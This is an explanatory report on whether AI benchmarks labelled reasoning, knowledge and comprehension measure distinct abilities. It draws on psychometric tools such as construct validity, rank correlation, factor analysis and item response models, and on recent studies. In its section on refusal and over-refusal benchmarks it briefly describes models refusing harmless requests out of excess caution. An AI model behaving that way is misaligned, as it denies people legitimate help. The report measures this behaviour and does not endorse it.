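# Why benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension rank AI models alike, and what that means for measuring distinct abilities

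## What benchmarks claim to measure and how their rankings are compared

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to text. Researchers and companies compare these models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks are named after an ability, such as reasoning, knowledge or reading comprehension, and people usually read a model's score as a measure of that ability. But benchmarks with different names tend to rank models in much the same order, so it is unclear whether they measure different things. Psychologists have faced the same problem with tests of human abilities for about a century, and they developed most of the tools for dealing with it.

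### Three benchmarks and their labels

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps and that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The model has to work out how many each person gets (96 cookies, so 6 each). Only the final number is scored, so a model that reaches 6 through muddled reasoning gets the same credit as one that reasons correctly.

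MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. One anatomy question asks which of the pharyngeal arches, ridges of tissue in the embryo's neck, develop into the hyoid bone. Someone who has never learned this is unlikely to work it out.

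*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) introduces NarrativeQA, a comprehension benchmark built from books and film scripts. One question is how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II* (he is her son). The annotators who wrote the questions saw only plot summaries and had to use their own words. This was meant to produce questions that require combining information from across a whole story rather than finding a matching phrase.

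How well the test meets that aim depends on how one runs it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind an evaluation suite called HELM, gives the model the summary instead of the book or script. A reader of the *Ghostbusters II* script has to infer Oscar's parentage from a scene around a baby buggy, but the summary states it. HELM scores the answers by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that occur in a reference answer and the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the model's. This score depends partly on terseness. If the reference is "her son" and a model replies "Oscar is her son", the shares are 2/4 and 2/2 and F1 is 0.67, although the reply is entirely correct.

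In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) give GSM8K the concept label "reasoning", MMLU "knowledge" and NarrativeQA "comprehension". These labels follow the benchmark creators' own descriptions or HELM's classifications, and they fit the items above well enough but fit some others badly. One MMLU item describes three lights that blink every two, three and five seconds and asks how many times all three blink together in seven minutes, counting both the start and the end. Answering it takes reasoning rather than recall, since one has to work out that the lights coincide every 30 seconds and then count 15 times, not 14. Some of MMLU's history items test reading comprehension, giving a long passage and asking what follows from it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves described MMLU as a test of both world knowledge and problem solving. Cobbe and colleagues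 attributed the difficulty of GSM8K to interpreting the question as well as reasoning through the steps.

### From a score to a claim

A score of 80% on GSM8K means that a model got four in five of these problems right, but people usually want to conclude more than that. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe the steps from a benchmark to a broader conclusion. The makers of a benchmark start with a phenomenon, which for GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning. They choose a task to represent it (word problems with short answers) and a metric to score the task (exact match with the right number), then use the score to make a claim about the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers intended. Most of the papers defined the phenomenon, but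 nearly half of those definitions were contested.

The further a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Anyone can check this by giving it the questions, because accuracy on them is a criterion, which is something that can be measured directly. One might also infer that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. This is harder to check because mathematical reasoning is a construct, an ability or property that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly.

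In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s, and two of its members explained it at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). In one of their examples, suppose scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Researchers can use X to predict sweating without interpreting what it measures. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. X also correlates with other students' ratings of who is tense (0.45), with how badly people think under painful electric shocks (0.55) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). If X measured ambition, it should also correlate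 with social class and vocational aims, but it hardly does. The case for anxiety rests on all these results together, including the weak correlations.

Cronbach and Meehl also gave a warning that applies to AI benchmarks. If two tests of the same construct do not correlate as expected, the correlation does not show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the way people have conceived of the construct.

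### Comparing two rankings

In AI benchmarks the test-takers are models, and the usual measure of how closely two benchmarks' rankings agree is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Raw scores depend on how hard the items are, but ρ depends only on the order of the models. Here are six invented models on two invented benchmarks.

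| Model | Reasoning score | Knowledge score | Reasoning rank | Knowledge rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 71 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 85 | 74 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 79 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 61 | 66 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 47 | 52 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| F | 33 | 58 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10. When there are no ties, the formula for n models is

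ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)),

which here gives 1 − 60/210, or about 0.71. Most people would call that a strong correlation. Even so, the best model on the reasoning benchmark comes only third on the knowledge benchmark, and of the 15 possible pairs of models the two benchmarks order four in opposite ways. A correlation of this size is a long way from an identical ranking.

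The value of ρ also depends heavily on the model population, the set of models used to compute it. If we keep only A, B and C, the knowledge benchmark ranks them in the reverse of the reasoning order, and ρ is −1. With all six models, ρ is higher because A, B and C beat D, E and F on both tests. A rank correlation is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the models behind it.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

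To judge whether a correlation of 0.71 between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark is too high, we need to know how strongly two reasoning benchmarks correlate with each other. If they correlate at 0.95, reasoning and knowledge look like distinct but related constructs. If they also correlate at only 0.71, the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" don't help us predict which benchmarks will agree.

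Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this comparison into a procedure. Tests have convergent validity when those of the same construct agree with one another, and discriminant validity when those of different constructs agree less. The paper argued that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with other tests, whereas psychologists had mostly worried about correlations that were too low. Its classic case is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of the test's subtests, which used memory, comprehension and vocabulary tasks, had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. They had correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, even where the kind of task was different. These figures gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate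 ability.

Every test measures a construct using a particular method, so two tests may agree because both are multiple-choice rather than because they require the same ability. Agreement that comes from a shared format or scoring rule is called a method effect. Detecting it requires at least two constructs, each measured by at least two methods, and a table of all the correlations among the resulting tests, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix ("trait" is the older word for construct).

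The smallest version has four tests, which could measure reasoning and knowledge, each in a multiple-choice and a free-response form. Four tests make six pairs, so the matrix can be written as a list. The numbers below are invented and illustrate three possible results.

| Pair of tests | What the two share | Distinct abilities | Empty labels | Format dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (choice) and reasoning (free) | Construct | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
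| Knowledge (choice) and knowledge (free) | Construct | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning (choice) and knowledge (choice) | Format | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning (free) and knowledge (free) | Format | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning (choice) and knowledge (free) | Neither | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Knowledge (choice) and reasoning (free) | Neither | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Under "Distinct abilities", the tests pass because those that share a construct agree well across formats, and better than pairs that share only a format or neither. Sharing a format raises agreement slightly (0.45 and 0.42, against 0.31 and 0.28 for pairs that share neither), but this method effect does no great harm. Under "Empty labels", the values in the first two rows look high enough for convergent validity, but those in the remaining rows are just as high, so discriminant validity is absent. Under "Format dominates",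 whether two tests are both multiple-choice predicts their agreement better than whether both test reasoning.

Campbell and Fiske stated these comparisons as four requirements. First, correlations between tests of the same construct by different methods should be clearly above zero. Second, they should exceed correlations between tests that share neither construct nor method. Third, they should exceed correlations between tests that share only a method. Fourth, the constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern across methods, a check that is informative only with three or more constructs. Much of the psychological evidence they collected failed the third requirement.

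Existing AI benchmarks do not fill such a grid, because nobody designed them to test every construct in every format. Desai and colleagues therefore use a looser version. They compute ρ for every pair of benchmarks, then compare the average for pairs with the same concept label with the average for pairs with different labels. The effect of format has to be analyzed separately.

### The first principal component and the general factor

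Even twelve benchmarks make 66 pairs, and a table of 66 correlations is hard to take in. Principal component analysis condenses it. The analysis first rescales each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how far the scores spread the models apart. Each model then gets a composite score, which is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. The first principal component is the weighted sum with the largest variance, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. Without that rule, doubling all the weights would always increase the variance.

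There is a simple formula for the case in which k tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value r. No test stands out, so the best weights are equal, and each is 1/√k. The plain sum of the k scores has variance k + k(k − 1)r, where the k comes from the tests' own variances and the rest from their correlations. With the weights in place, this becomes 1 + (k − 1)r. The total variance of the k tests is k, so the share that the first principal component captures is

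(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For 12 tests that correlate at 0.73, this share is (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12 = 9.03/12, or about 75%. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would be 1/12, or about 8%.

A figure like 75% is mostly the average correlation in another form, since the formula approaches r as k grows. It also can't be used to tell whether the labels mark distinct abilities. Suppose the 12 benchmarks fall into two groups of six, with correlations of 0.85 within each group and 0.63 between the groups. The average over all 66 pairs is again 0.73, and the first principal component again takes 75% of the variance. Yet this set has good discriminant validity, while a uniform set, in which every correlation is 0.73, has none. The difference appears in the second principal component, the composite that captures the most variance left over from the first. It takes about 12% of the variance in the grouped set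 and about 2% in the uniform one.

Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis, which only summarizes the scores. A factor is an unobserved quantity that is supposed to account for the correlations between scores. Each test has a loading, which in the one-factor case is its correlation with the factor. If a single factor accounts for all the agreement, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, so 12 tests that each load at 0.854 would all correlate at 0.73. A general factor is one on which all the tests in a set load positively and which accounts for much of the variation in scores.

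A general factor may reflect something other than a general ability, as a real matrix discussed by Campbell and Fiske illustrates. People answered questions about mechanical and electrical facts, each in verbal and pictorial form. Tests with the same content in different forms correlated at 0.61 and 0.51, those with different content in the same form at 0.63 and 0.64, and those with neither in common at 0.49 and 0.45. The psychologist P. E. Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the items for 21–22%, and their content for 11–12%. The general factor might be real competence, perhaps from time spent in industrial workshops. It might also come from what the verbal and pictorial forms had in common, such as multiple-choice answers, or from differences in how hard people tried. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the general factor would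 remain uninterpretable until someone added methods that differed more and traits that were more independent.

### The item response model

Everything so far works with one score per benchmark. Item response models go down to the single answer. They suppose that each model has a latent trait θ, an unobserved quantity that predicts which items it gets right, and in the simplest version each item has just one property, its difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

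P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A model with θ = 1 has a one-half chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty b = 1. On an easier item, with b = −1, the exponent is −2 and the chance is 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 88%. On a harder item, with b = 3, the chance is about 12%. Nobody knows θ or b beforehand, so a fitting procedure estimates them by choosing the values that make the whole table of right and wrong answers as probable as possible.

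In this model, a system with a higher θ is more likely to answer each item correctly, so the model cannot represent one system being better at recall and another at arithmetic. This makes it useful for comparing two benchmarks. Desai and colleagues pool the answers from a pair of benchmarks, hide 20% of them and fit the model to the rest twice, once with a single θ per system for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then compare how well the two versions predict the hidden answers, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate θs predict no better than a shared one, the items provide no evidence that the benchmarks require different abilities.

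The test depends on the assumption that each benchmark measures one thing, which Desai and colleagues say probably fails for some of theirs. MMLU is an obvious candidate, since its questions cover topics as different as blinking lights and hyoid bones. Multiple-choice items cause a smaller problem. The formula lets the chance of a correct answer approach zero on very hard items, but a model that guesses at random among four options will still be right a quarter of the time.

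## How closely the rankings agree

In September 2026 Desai and colleagues published a direct test of whether labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" predict which benchmarks rank models alike. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, some testing capabilities and others testing safety properties, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. On average, two capability benchmarks with the same label agreed no more closely than two with different labels.

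### The models and the benchmarks

The smallest model in the study, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, has half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the largest, DeepSeek V3, has 685 billion. The study also includes closed models of undisclosed size, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A range this wide tends to raise correlations, but the main result held separately for the older and newer halves of the models.

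Desai and colleagues used at most 1,000 items from each benchmark. They gave the models no worked examples and told them to answer in a fixed form, often a single letter. They also limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (words or parts of words). The LSAT benchmark consists of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and this format kept a model from writing out any steps in its answer before choosing a letter. On GSM8K a model could write out steps, because the instructions asked for a short step-by-step solution. Some of the "reasoning" scores therefore partly measure how well a model picks an answer straight away.

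The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, meaning that the best model scored near the maximum and led the median model by less than 5% of the score range. One of these was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts. The other four ranked models differently from the published HELM results, for reasons that were clear from the models' answers. For example, bAbI includes questions such as how to get from the office to the garden, where the right answer is "west north". The instructions told models to reply with a single word, so a model that followed them got no credit. There were 52 such items, and 47 of the models scored zero on all of them.

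This second check was coarse because only three models appeared in both studies, and with three models and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Of the 14 benchmarks in both studies, the ten that were kept had an average ρ of 0.74 with HELM's scores, which is only slightly reassuring.

Of the 48 benchmarks that remained, 17 test capabilities.

| Concept label | Benchmarks kept |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K, MATH, LSAT, LegalSupport, HellaSwag, EntityMatching, DataImputation, Synthetic Reasoning |
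| Knowledge | MMLU, MedQA, OpenbookQA, TruthfulQA, NaturalQuestions |
| Comprehension | NarrativeQA, RAFT |
| Summarization | XSum, CNN/DailyMail |

"Reasoning" is a broad category here. Besides mathematics and logic puzzles, it includes EntityMatching, in which a model decides whether two records describe the same thing, and DataImputation, in which it fills in a missing value in a table. Without BoolQ, "comprehension" is too narrow, because it is measured only by NarrativeQA's questions about stories and by RAFT, which its makers describe as a text classification benchmark. One RAFT task is to decide whether a message is hate speech.

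### Agreement within and between labels

Desai and colleagues resampled whole families of models to get confidence intervals for the average correlations. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 14B and 32B, for example, come from one developer and one generation, so counting them as three independent pieces of evidence would make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers drew families at random, with some drawn more than once and others not at all, and recomputed the correlations. They repeated this many times and used the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

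With summarization excluded, the mean rank correlation (ρ) was the same to two decimal places for pairs of benchmarks with the same capability label as for pairs with different labels (a difference of −0.00). Under the study's criterion, any difference below 0.05 is a sign that the labels don't separate the benchmarks.

The 15 benchmarks behind this number form 105 pairs, of which 39 share a label and 66 do not. The same-label pairs include 28 for reasoning, 10 for knowledge and only one for comprehension, so the result is mostly about reasoning and knowledge. A single pair can't show whether comprehension is a coherent construct, let alone a distinct one.

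The calculation excludes summarization because its two benchmarks separated from the rest. The separation might mean that summarizing is a distinct ability, but the scoring rule could explain it just as well. Both benchmarks use ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a model's summary shares with a reference summary, and no other capability benchmark in the study uses it.

A difference of zero also doesn't show how strong the agreement is, since the difference would be zero whether every correlation were 0.9 or 0.3. Desai and colleagues describe the correlations within groups of benchmarks as generally strong and positive. They also report that the mean correlation was 0.29 higher within capability labels than within safety labels, where many correlations were near zero or negative. Epoch AI's data, discussed below, give a better idea of how strong the agreement is, though for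 other benchmarks and models.

### One latent trait or two

Two benchmarks whose items require different abilities might still rank models alike if models that are good at one are usually good at the other. The item-level test checks for this by measuring how much the AUC rises when each benchmark gets its own latent trait. A gain of 0.01 means that using separate traits puts one more pair in the right order out of 100 random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

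| Pairs of benchmarks | Mean gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, giving each benchmark in a pair its own trait should help most when one tests reasoning and the other tests knowledge. Separate traits instead helped slightly more when both benchmarks were labelled "reasoning". So the items don't support the idea that the eight reasoning benchmarks share something the knowledge benchmarks lack.

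Separate traits gained almost nothing when both benchmarks tested knowledge (0.002), and more when one tested knowledge and the other reasoning (0.011). Desai and colleagues conclude that knowledge and reasoning cannot be told apart, which is a fair summary given how small all these gains are. But the knowledge benchmarks do seem to group together more than the reasoning benchmarks do. This may be because all four knowledge benchmarks in this test are multiple-choice.

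The test requires answers that are scored as either right or wrong, and only 37 of the 48 benchmarks have them. NarrativeQA is excluded because it gives partial credit for overlapping words. This leaves RAFT as the only comprehension benchmark, so it can't be compared with another of the same label.

### A control: refusal and over-refusal

Finding no difference means little if the method can't detect one, and refusal and over-refusal benchmarks offer a way to check whether it can. Refusal benchmarks contain harmful requests and give models credit for declining them. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and give models credit for helping. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks because a model can do well on refusal benchmarks just by being too cautious.

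The method clearly separated refusal from over-refusal. Models that did better on one type of benchmark tended to do worse on the other, with a mean ρ of −0.42 and a confidence interval entirely below zero. Treating the two as separate traits gave a gain of 0.062, about three times the gain for two refusal benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks use another language model to classify answers as refusals. When Desai and colleagues replaced that judge on four benchmarks, the correlation moved only from −0.42 to −0.48.

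This is an easy case, though, because a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on refusal and zero on over-refusal, so the two scores are opposed almost by construction. A shared latent trait can only represent benchmarks on which the same models do well, so part of the 0.062 probably comes from the scores running in opposite directions. The control shows that the method can detect opposites, but not that it would detect two distinct abilities correlated at, say, 0.6, which is a more realistic picture of reasoning and knowledge. One way to test this is to simulate answers from models with two such abilities and measure the gain.

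Two benchmarks can also have a fairly high rank correlation even though their items behave quite differently. CALM, a benchmark for social bias, correlates at 0.57 with EntityMatching, yet the gain from separate traits is 0.063, as large as for refusal and over-refusal.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reached a similar result without fixing the number of traits at one per benchmark. It analyzed answers from 100 models to more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, allowing several latent traits and using no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, correlated at 0.97 with the general reasoning dimension. The correlation was 0.81 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.70 for the competition problems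 in MATH.

No separate dimension for knowledge appeared, but there was little data that could have revealed one, because only six of the 16 benchmarks tested capabilities and the other ten came from a safety suite. Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Some of the figures are also well below 1. If MATH and GPQA had only the general reasoning dimension in common, their scores would correlate at about 0.70 × 0.81, or 0.57.

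### Epoch AI's correlation matrix

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results, has published rank correlations for 15 benchmarks. The median over all pairs is 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. (The page with the full matrix gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and at one point lists the two medians in the wrong order, but Epoch AI's newsletter confirms the figures used here.)

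If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks from the same category (ρ = 0.79) rank about 20% of all pairs of models in opposite orders. For two benchmarks from different categories (ρ = 0.68), the share is about 25%.

Unlike Desai and colleagues, Epoch found that the category matters a little. Its gap of 0.11 is more than twice Desai and colleagues' threshold of 0.05, although Epoch compared medians and they compared means. One plausible reason is that "mathematics" and "coding" are narrower labels than "reasoning", at least when "reasoning" includes both law school puzzles and gaps in tables. The two studies also used different models, and Epoch gives no confidence interval for the gap.

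The 0.73 figure also calls for some caution. Companies and researchers don't run every model on every benchmark, so Epoch kept only benchmarks for which each pair had at least five models in common. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a ρ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Age differences between models can also raise the correlation. METR's Time Horizons, one of the benchmarks, includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

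Epoch treats this general agreement as a reason to summarize capability in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The median correlation between the ECI and the benchmarks is 0.90, which is high partly because the index is calculated from these same benchmarks. The lowest correlation is perhaps more informative, since at least one benchmark correlates with the index at only 0.46 despite being an input.

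The level of agreement varies by benchmark. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 models on 15 benchmarks and measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Each benchmark's average τ with others in its domain ranged from 0.52 (24% of pairs reversed) for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 0.79 (about 10% reversed) for the science questions in ARC and the graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA.

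Qian and colleagues did not compare across domains, but one of their domains, "Knowledge and understanding", is mixed enough to come close. It includes MMLU-Pro alongside EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Average agreement with the rest of the group was 0.75 for both EQ-Bench and IFEval, but only 0.65 for MMLU-Pro. The similarity between these rankings does not seem to come from shared subject matter.

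At the low end, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a median ρ of 0.34 between the accuracy rankings of 14 models on four benchmarks, among them GSM8K and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. The uncertainty is large; for GSM8K and CogniLoad, another of the four, ρ was 0.59 with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.93. Even so, one can't assume that two reasoning benchmarks will correlate highly.

### How measurement error limits a correlation

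Some of the disagreement between two benchmarks comes from chance. A model may happen to know the answers to the particular questions on one benchmark. It may also answer the same question differently on different runs, since most models pick their words partly at random. So even two benchmarks that measured exactly the same ability would not have a correlation of 1.

Suppose that a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a true score, which it would get on average over endless similar items, and an error. The reliability of a benchmark is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from the true scores. If the errors on the two benchmarks are independent of each other and of the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance between the benchmarks, but they do increase the variance of each. The correlation divides the covariance by the two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

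r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

The square root is the highest correlation one should expect, even if the true scores agree perfectly. The formula is exact for ordinary (Pearson) correlations and a reasonable approximation for rank correlations.

One can estimate reliability by splitting the data into two random halves and correlating their results. If the halves correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for their shorter length and puts the reliability of the full test at 2r/(1 + r). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this method to study whether irrelevant text in a prompt affects different models on the same questions. On MMLU-Pro the reliability was at least 0.75 for all eight models, so correlations between models could have reached about that size despite the noise. The actual correlations were near zero, so the models differed in which questions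 the text affected.

For benchmark scores, reliability depends on the number of items and on how far apart the models are. The table below gives a simplified calculation for models whose true accuracy averages 50%, treating each answer as an independent draw. (Real items differ in difficulty, which makes the errors somewhat smaller.)

| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Reliability with 30 items | Reliability with 1,000 items | Ceiling for the correlation between the two tests |
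|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

Even a 30-item test is fairly reliable when the models differ widely in ability. When they are similar in ability, the differences in their scores are mostly noise, and 0.46 would be the highest correlation to expect. A low correlation among closely matched models is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks measure different things.

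Tests this short are common. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, which may be one reason it had the lowest agreement in the study by Qian and colleagues. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares rankings of 11 models from a single run on AIME 2024 with a reference ranking. Kendall's τ was about 0.82, so roughly five of the 55 pairs of models came out in the wrong order. The questions stayed the same, so this disagreement reflects only the randomness in the models' answers.

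Changing the questions adds more noise. Qian and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of questions for shortened benchmarks, about a third of the full length, and compared the resulting rankings. Two rankings from the same benchmark had an average τ of 0.76 in mathematics, 0.73 in general reasoning and 0.58 in knowledge and understanding. Two different full-length benchmarks from the same domain agreed about as well. Rankings from full-length benchmarks would be more stable, but a good part of the disagreement between benchmarks may still be noise.

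The true correlation behind Epoch's median of 0.73 therefore depends on how reliable the benchmarks are. If the typical reliability were 0.95, the true correlation would be about 0.77. If it were 0.85, the true correlation would be 0.86, and if it were 0.73, the true rankings would be identical. Telling which is right requires knowing the reliability of each benchmark for the models in question.

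Measurement error could also hide a real difference between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Suppose reasoning benchmarks had a reliability of 0.70 and knowledge benchmarks had a reliability of 0.95. Two reasoning benchmarks with a true correlation of 0.90 would have an observed correlation of 0.63. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark with a true correlation of 0.77 would also have an observed correlation of 0.63. The observed correlations would then not show that the reasoning benchmarks are more closely related to each other than to the knowledge benchmark.

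In Desai and colleagues' data, the benchmark most likely to have low reliability is MATH, which has only 30 items in their sample. It appears in 7 of the 39 pairs that share a label (18%) and in 7 of the 66 that do not (11%), so its noise lowers the within-label average more. But if noise reduced MATH's correlations from 0.70 to 0.64, the difference between the two averages would change by less than 0.01. Low reliability could hide a gap as large as Epoch's 0.11 only if it affected many of the reasoning benchmarks, and most of those have far more items than MATH.

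Desai and colleagues' finding is therefore probably not just a product of noise, but it is narrow. For these 15 benchmarks and 53 models, knowing that two benchmarks share a label does not help predict how well their rankings agree. This result is about averages, and it would hold even if every pair of benchmarks ranked a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders. It also does not show that the benchmarks measure a single ability, because two distinct abilities would produce the same result if they nearly always improved together.

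## The view that the benchmarks measure one general ability

Two benchmarks with different names might rank models alike because both measure the same ability. On this view, a model that does well on GSM8K also does well on MMLU because it is more capable in general. "Reasoning" and "knowledge" would then describe the questions, but not what separates strong models from weak ones. This explanation is simple and fits Desai and colleagues' result, and psychologists have defended a version of it for people since 1904.

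### General intelligence in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He compared preparatory school boys' marks in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, along with a measure of how well they could tell musical pitches apart. All the correlations were positive. Spearman concluded that performance in every subject depends on one common function, plus something specific to that subject.

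The evidence for this was the pattern of the correlations as well as their sign. If a single factor explains the correlations, each one is the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor. So if any four tests are split into two pairs, multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the product of all four loadings, however the tests are paired. Spearman developed this check in later work. Classics, French, English and music can be paired in three ways, which give 0.83 × 0.51 = 0.42, 0.78 × 0.57 = 0.44 and 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42. These products are close to equal, as a single factor requires.

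Psychologists have since found positive correlations among almost all tests of human cognitive ability. Ilić and Gignac (2024) summarize this research in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reporting an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

### The first large test on language models

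Ilić and Gignac tested whether language models show the same pattern. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variants, so they filtered out close copies and kept 591. Two looser filters, which kept 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

Researchers assigned 12 tests, three each, to four abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Models' scores were positively correlated for all 66 pairs of tests. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73, well above the average for people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores.

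Ilić and Gignac planned a structure with a general factor at the top, four ability factors below it, and the tests at the bottom, but the analysis did not support the four abilities. When they fitted the structure, two of the ability factors had negative residual variance. Residual variance is the part of an ability's variance that the general factor leaves unexplained. A variance is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so the solution was invalid. This may be because the tests did not group as the researchers had classified them. For example, they classified HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, as a reasoning test. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had classified as a reading test.

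A single factor did not fit well either. If one factor explained the correlations among four tests, Spearman's check would give the same product for all three ways of pairing them. For HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K and a set of MMLU questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics, pairing the first two and the last two gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, while the other two pairings both give 0.42. At least one pair in the first pairing must therefore share something beyond a general factor. They may share content, since one pair is about everyday situations and the other about mathematics. They may also share a level of difficulty, since the average scores were 72% and 74% on the first pair but 18% and 43% on the second. Easy tests spread out the weaker models and hard tests spread out the stronger ones, so tests of similar difficulty can correlate more strongly even if they all measure one ability.

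Ilić and Gignac's final statistical model had a general factor for all 12 tests, a second factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and three extra terms for pairs of tests that agreed especially closely. Loadings averaged 0.81 on the general factor and 0.50 on the knowledge-and-reading factor. The model fitted acceptably, but they arrived at it after seeing the data, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

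They also reported an omega hierarchical of 0.94, compared with values in the mid to high 0.80s for human test batteries. Suppose one adds up each model's scores on all the tests. Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in this total that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / (variance of the total score).

For a plain sum of standardized scores, the published averages give (12 × 0.81)² / (12 + 132 × 0.73), or about 0.87, so the 0.94 presumably rests on a different weighting. Either figure makes the total a good measure of the general factor, but it is much weaker evidence about any single test, because the tests' peculiarities partly cancel out in a sum. Twelve tests that correlated with each other at only 0.30, and shared only a general factor, would still reach 0.84.

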